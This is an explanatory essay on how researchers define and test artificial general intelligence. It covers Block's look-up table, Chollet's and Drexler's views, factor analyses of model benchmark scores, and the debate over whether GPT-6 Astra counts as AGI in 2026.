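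Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. His machine has that capacity, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that the copier is intelligent. If a machine's makers instead gave it ways of learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine itself with what it did.

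The table would be too large to build. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Storing only one reply to each possible remark would shrink the table, but the person's 50 remarks could still come in 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. Someone could amend the definition to require that a machine avoid this explosion in size, but Block replies that they would then be judging the machine partly by its inner workings, as he recommends.

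A language model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes. That is too small to hold a list of replies to every possible conversation, yet the model responds sensibly in conversations that, after a few exchanges, are unlike any that came before. It must have learned rules that are much shorter than such a list.

However, short rules are not always general. A tiny program could replace the table of sums for numbers below a million, but if it has room for only six digits, it can't add seven-digit numbers either. A model's small size shows that it has compressed what it learned, but we have to test it on new cases to find out how widely its rules apply.

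### Skill that someone paid for

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things. Chollet argues that we can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can supply the skill through built-in knowledge or training data. He concludes that success at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

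This also explains a common complaint among AI researchers, that people stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. Chollet answers that researchers showed intelligence in creating the chess program, and people mistakenly expected the program itself to have it. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do a particular task.

Whether 10,000 skills are evidence of general intelligence depends on how the system acquired them. If each skill required its own data and engineers, having 10,000 is no evidence that the system could pick up another without the same work. But if some skills appeared as a by-product of training for others, more may appear the same way.

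### Services that build other services

A collection of skills could also be general if it could add new skills to itself. Oxford researcher Eric Drexler argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being good at something. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system and then give users a fixed copy.

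Eric Drexler thought general ability did not have to belong to a single agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large set of specialized systems for work such as translation, aircraft design and theorem proving. Some of these services would design, train and test new ones. In a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he summed this up as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

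He describes all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. Software could represent each request as a list of numbers and send the request to the service with the most similar list. If the request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service trains a new system for it. If that fails, automated AI research looks for better network designs, training methods and data. The first use of a new skill therefore requires data and computing time, but later uses require much less.

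This answers Chollet's argument, because the collection can get its next skill without human help. But the services that build other services do all the adapting. Adding them moves Drexler's collection from something like System A, the imaginary system that does 10,000 jobs but can't learn another, towards System B, which can learn any job. Drexler's real disagreement is with people who expect AGI to be a single agent.

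Drexler's scheme could fail when a new task looks like an old one. GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game about combining keys for Breakout, and a collection that made the same mistake would send the task to its Breakout service without detecting that it needed a new one. Waiting a day for a new service is also acceptable in bookkeeping but not for a robot assisting in surgery. Drexler expected different services to run on largely separate systems, whereas one language model now provides many of them.

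### The g factor in people

If a model's skills were all unrelated, its performance on one would not help predict its performance on the others. Psychologists have studied how abilities are related in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He proposed that a general factor, g, explains this.

To extract such a factor, researchers put all the test scores on a common scale and find the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. This is called the first principal component. If each of K tests has the same correlation r with every other, the component's share of the total variation is

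(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

A single factor would account for 20% of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, and 60% if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Different sets of tests produce almost the same general factor, called g, and it predicts success at school and work.

Even so, g may not be a single ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests. Suppose people have 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance in scores, even though no general ability exists. Tests could also correlate because abilities help each other develop.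 For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

### The same analysis for language models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* treats models as the test-takers. It collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming and two levels of mathematics. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

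Some of this reflects the fact that newer models do better at nearly everything. To remove the trend, the study fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analyzed how far each model fell above or below it. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71, for which the formula gives 77%. The study also looked at models that came out close together:

| Models | Number | Share of the first component |
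|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The "fall" in the title is the drop from 92% to 77%, which the study attributes to companies starting to specialize their models. The common factor is well supported, but the evidence that it weakened is thin. With only seven models per period, chance has a large effect. When the scores were shuffled to remove any real connection between tests, the first component still reached about 58% in one case out of 20. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences are increasingly due to chance, which lowers the correlations. The study suggests that a second factor may have appeared, separating reasoning from recall, but could not confirm it statistically.

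It also reports that most of the tests correlate negatively with one another once it subtracts the common factor, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But the subtraction alone would produce much the same result. Because the five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, so low scores have to balance a high one. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 the study found.

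Larger studies also found a strong common factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models on 12 tests. They used a bifactor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as splitting each score into three parts:

score = a × g + b × s + error

Here g is shared by all the tests, s is shared only by tests of one kind, and g and s are assumed to be unrelated. The weights a and b differ from test to test. On a common scale, a² is the share of a test's variation that comes from g. The average a was 0.81, and g accounted for about 66% of the variation overall.

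Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) got 75% for 156 models on ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also got 75%, for eight tests in Danish. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 on benchmarks of different types.

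Not every analysis finds such a dominant factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, score high on a weak second component. A 2023 study of 29 models, summarized in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can't find an ability that none of its tests measures.

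Adaptation may be one of the missing abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This suggests skill at unfamiliar puzzles may be partly separate from the common factor. However, the 0.87 correlation comes from only six models.

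### One ability or one budget?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, most tasks depend on a single ability, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

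For example, suppose three companies each train a model on 1,000 unrelated skills and divide their budgets equally among them. The models will rank in order of budget on every skill. A factor analysis would show an almost perfect common factor, even though learning one skill didn't help with the other 999. Training data can have the same effect, because a company that collects more of the web improves its coverage of law, medicine and cooking together. In the study of 29 models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

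Ilić and Gignac called what they measured "achievement" rather than "intelligence". This is sensible, since their data can't separate a model's ability to learn from how much it has practiced.

Training a model on one skill and then testing it on others is more informative than comparing finished models. Hu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning and found that gains in one subject spread mainly to subjects that needed similar reasoning. That favors the contingent explanation for this kind of training, but pretraining on varied text may work differently. Epoch AI also leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because of the Claude pattern, but accepts that the evidence is weak. If that explanation is right, models can keep improving in all areas only while developers can pay for each gain.

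### Where a collection and a general learner would differ

A collection of skills and a general learner could have identical scores today but differ in how much practice they need to learn another skill. In a collection of unrelated skills, the thousandth takes as much practice to add as the tenth. A general learner should need less practice each time because it can reuse more of what it knows. Developers could measure this by saving versions of a model after it had learned 10, 100 and 1,000 skills, then teaching each version the same 50 new ones, so that differences in task difficulty don't affect the comparison. If all three versions needed about 10,000 examples per skill, the earlier skills had not helped. If they needed 10,000, 3,000 and 900 respectively, the model was getting better at learning.

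Rare events would also distinguish a wide collection of skills from general intelligence. Chollet mentions fully self-driving cars and household robots as systems that need to handle situations their makers did not plan for. Suppose a delivery robot could meet a million kinds of unusual event, each on one trip in ten million. Together, these events would affect about one trip in ten. A robot that had practiced half of the kinds and could not cope with the rest would fail on about 5% of trips. Testers could stage such events in a simulator and compare error rates for common and rare ones. They would also need to have people attempt the same cases, because the rare events may be harder as well.

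Some tasks do not exist when a model is trained. Block answered the objection that his machine would not know the latest news by saying that a person can be intelligent without knowing it. A castaway who returned after 25 years could catch up by asking questions. Block's complete machine could too, because its list includes sensible replies to any news someone types. A collection of realistic size would not include those replies.

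To measure how much more a model struggles with new tasks than people do, researchers could wait for a new accounting rule or piece of software, then give the model and a group of people the same instructions and test them on it. They would also test both on an older rule or program of similar difficulty. If the model's score fell from 90% on the old task to 70% on the new one, while people's fell from 85% to 75%, the model would have lost 10 points more. Researchers would then average this difference over enough such tasks to get a reliable estimate.

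The Wisconsin card-sorting task tests a smaller kind of adaptation. In Haznitrama and colleagues' version, the unstated sorting rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row. They scored each rule as 5 divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so eight guesses scored 0.625. Eleven people averaged 0.84 when they could see their past moves, as the models could. More of the ten models reached the human range on this test than on the study's other two. But the task dates from the 1940s, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, so it tests whether they can switch between familiar rules more than whether they can learn an unfamiliar kind of rule.

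Other work is hard to test because nobody can list it in advance. An office manager may have to deal with a flooded storeroom one week and a bankrupt supplier the next. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives an idea of how much of a job is like this. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of requests. If 80 kinds have come up only once in 1,000 requests, about 8% of the next requests will be of a new kind. A system trained only on the kinds in the record would have no skill prepared for that 8%, while a general learner should manage many of them.

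Employers could test this by using a system in several offices for six months and recording every time someone had to supply new training data, add a tool or rewrite the prompt. Kriuk argues that such help means developers have moved the human's role instead of removing it. That is a little harsh, since new employees need help too, so the employers should keep the same record for a person in the same job. If the system's need for help fell as quickly as the employee's, without its makers retraining it, the system would be learning the work. Retraining by the system's own services, as Drexler proposed, would count as learning.

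## On what grounds do people say that AGI has or has not arrived?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in an essay that AGI was already here. Researchers still disagree at the end of 2026, partly about what models can do. But many accept the same evidence and apply different definitions of AGI.

### General from the start

Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The models of 2023 did many of those things badly, but that doesn't refute the claim if generality is separate from performance. Morris and colleagues partly agreed, since they put ChatGPT in the "general" column of their grid, at the "emerging" level.

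Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can attempt almost anything else. This isn't true of people. Someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still be able to do math, play chess and compose music. He replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

The weak point is the phrase "not trained to do". A company may not have planned for its model to translate recipes into Welsh, but the web contains recipes, Welsh text and many translations. As Chollet pointed out, a task can be new to the developer but covered by the system's training data. Most of what surprised people in 2023 was therefore evidence of breadth. GPT-4's short passages combining six randomly chosen skills were better evidence of adaptation, because nearly all of those combinations were probably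 missing from its training data.

### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature that February. They used a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they looked for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They did not require a system to be perfect, master every task, think as people do or surpass humans.

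They sorted the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

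Chen and colleagues concluded that models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people reach it. Models have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled other famous problems, so there is now a good case that they have reached the third tier too, at least in mathematics.

They also answered the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. According to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, their evidence included theorems that models had helped to prove and scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed. They called it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" to keep predicting that models will fail at the next step beyond what they have achieved, in a passage quoted in the reading notes *February 4, 2026* (2026).

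A correct new proof is a fair answer to anyone who predicted that models would fail on new problems. But *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven different claims that go by the name "stochastic parrot", and some are much harder to refute with evidence than others. For example, a new proof doesn't contradict the claim that models don't understand what they write, and it's unclear what result would.

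Another objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true, but it assumes that only the final skill counts. Chollet's measure also counts the practice that went into the skill. The player who needed only one year to master chess would probably also learn a new game, such as Go, faster.

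### Replies to the Nature article

Several critics say the article changed definitions partway through. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, points out that they first define AGI by what humans can do, then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to expect skills that involve the body. Chen and colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio. Story replies that such an alien could be intelligent without being able to do almost everything humans can.

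The article also says that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter, objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example doesn't address this. ARC Prize's games now provide a little evidence on this point. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities they test, and GPT-6 Astra had to discover for itself what counted as winning each game, although it didn't have to decide whether winning was worthwhile.

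In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that people's behavior is good evidence of their intelligence because nobody has another explanation for that behavior. He says language models' behavior does have another explanation, because engineers built them to predict tokens. He would accept that a machine had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behavior.

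The argument that a model lacks general intelligence because it only predicts tokens sets a standard no machine could meet, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same argument would count against people. Saying that a model predicts tokens also leaves most of its behavior unexplained, including whether it works out a sum or recalls the answer.

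The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more modest version of the argument on Daily Nous. Like Block, he starts with a giant look-up table, and he adds that people infer intelligence from behavior partly because they know how other people came to behave that way. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if the shop is known to sell good imitations. This is a reason to study how models reach their answers. Yang and colleagues did so with Llama 3 and found parts of the model that track the role a word plays in a pattern, which is evidence that it does not simply recall answers for that task.

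In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defend the older meaning of AGI, which required flexibility in new situations. They compare models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do the same with new photographs. The pigeons showed what Chollet calls local generalization, which doesn't suggest that they could learn an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

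Some of their evidence comes from comparing how models and people rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models still gave confident answers. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference. The finding dates from 2025, and researchers could repeat the comparison with current models.

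Other parts of the reply are less convincing now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the early proofs of Erdős problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, some of them for problems that were open only because few people had worked on them. Since then, models have settled the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had certainly not neglected. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Even if that forecast is right, slow adoption could explain it as well as limited ability could.

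### Announcements in September 2026

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said at least twice that AGI has arrived. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a definition based on an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value, according to Fortune (2026). Few researchers would accept that definition, because one successful app might satisfy it even if the AI could do nothing else.

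On September 6, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. Fortune (2026) later reported that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial motive. Nvidia had supplied the chips that trained Astra. The motive is a good reason not to rely on Huang's word, but it doesn't affect what Astra can do.

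Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was more cautious. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said at the launch that people might look back and decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. He later said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* notes that he admits definitions differ and emphasizes a system's ability to learn and adapt.

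OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but it is much harder to show that Astra does this than to show that it can win a set of games.

The consultancy Forrester classed Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. But Diario TI reports that Forrester also acknowledged that Astra's learning lasts only for one session and its collaboration is still unreliable.

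### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet that tests AI on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write obituaries and short biographies without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
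| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks $2,000. Accepting 10-to-1 odds like these makes sense only for someone who is at least about 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000).

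Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that failure would be strong evidence against it. A system that managed all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last row, which hardly anyone alive could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also points out that Marcus had helped to write a different definition. That definition, by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares an AI with a well-educated adult, which is a lower standard than winning a Pulitzer.

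The bet tests breadth more than adaptation. The rules allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work to prepare for each task, and only the video game task explicitly requires quick learning. A company could in principle win with a system much like the imaginary System A, which does many jobs well but can't learn another, provided someone trained it to learn video games quickly.

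On September 3, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, in a passage quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. After Huang's post, he said that Astra met only one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The judges have until the deadline and beyond, but results since then bear on at least three tasks:

- **Checkable proofs.** Models have written enormous proofs in Lean, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. The clarified rules ask for something different, which is to convert 20 existing papers from different areas of mathematics without a single failure.
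- **Scientific discovery.** The Riemann proof is important enough, but Alpöge guided the work, and the task allows "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's October papers mostly needed only one prompt, so the judges would have to decide whether any of them changed its field.
- **New games.** Several models have nearly perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those are small and turn-based, which falls short of "almost any new video game".

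### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society reviewed the September claims a week after Astra's release and compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra was AGI.

These are some of the tests, with later results added:

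| Test | Evidence for Astra in September 2026 | Later results, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (pass for a human in conversation) | Only from earlier GPT models | GPT-4.5 had already passed one version in 2025 |
| Lovelace Test (create something that the designers can't explain by its design) | Only from earlier GPT models | Someone has to judge what counts as an explanation |
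| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 62.7%, or 99.9% with the provider adapter | GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the adapter |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | Models have since solved famous open problems |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | No pass mark for AGI |
| Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) | 59.3% | No pass mark for AGI |
| AutomationBench (automating long workflows) | 41.4% | No pass mark for AGI |
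| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Eight needed by the end of 2027 |
| Coffee Test (make coffee in a stranger's kitchen) | Astra has no body | Needs a robot |

Few of these can be called a pass or a fail. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench means that most of the workflows were not completed, but we would need to know how an office worker would score before counting it against Astra. The score also measures how much the model can already do, and a low score could come from poor adaptation or just from careless mistakes in a long series of steps.

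The AGI Society distinguishes between abilities that a system has failed to show in tests and abilities that have not been tested. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Likewise, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. If one company's model proves theorems and another's drives a car, that shows what AI can do as a field, but it doesn't make either model more general.

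Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, doubts that a single test for AGI is possible. He told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" but leaves out many other aspects of human intelligence.

### When people agree about the model

Joscha Bach objects that today's systems have to be trained on the entire internet and then use vast amounts of computing power on even the simplest query, so a better score would not persuade him. Agüera y Arcas doesn't dispute how much text the models are trained on, but he calls them general because of what they can do after training. Bach cares about how little a system needs to learn those abilities. A new experiment on an existing model couldn't settle this disagreement, but a model that learned as much from a small library would satisfy both of them.

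Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. He and Shane Legg once defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, and by that definition he comes close to calling Astra AGI. But Goertzel also wants a creative spark, and he sees limits in how current models learn. The limits on learning are easier to test, because researchers can check whether a model can still do next month what it worked out today. Whether models are creative depends on what counts as creativity. Models have now found proofs that surprised leading mathematicians, but people chose the problems.

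ARC Prize and Brockman mostly agree about Astra as well. Live Science reports that the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it the best model they had ever tested and praised how efficiently it learned. Yet the foundation won't call it AGI. Brockman is willing to generalize from the games and OpenAI's other results, but ARC Prize first wants to see the same ability in less tidy settings.

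That last difference is about facts, and so is Marcus's main doubt. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepts that the model is probably a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, something he has recommended for years. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Researchers could test this by giving Astra's successors and human beginners the same unfamiliar work, with unclear goals and changing rules. If the models did about as well as the people, Marcus's prediction would be wrong, but Bach could still point to the amount of text the models had needed.
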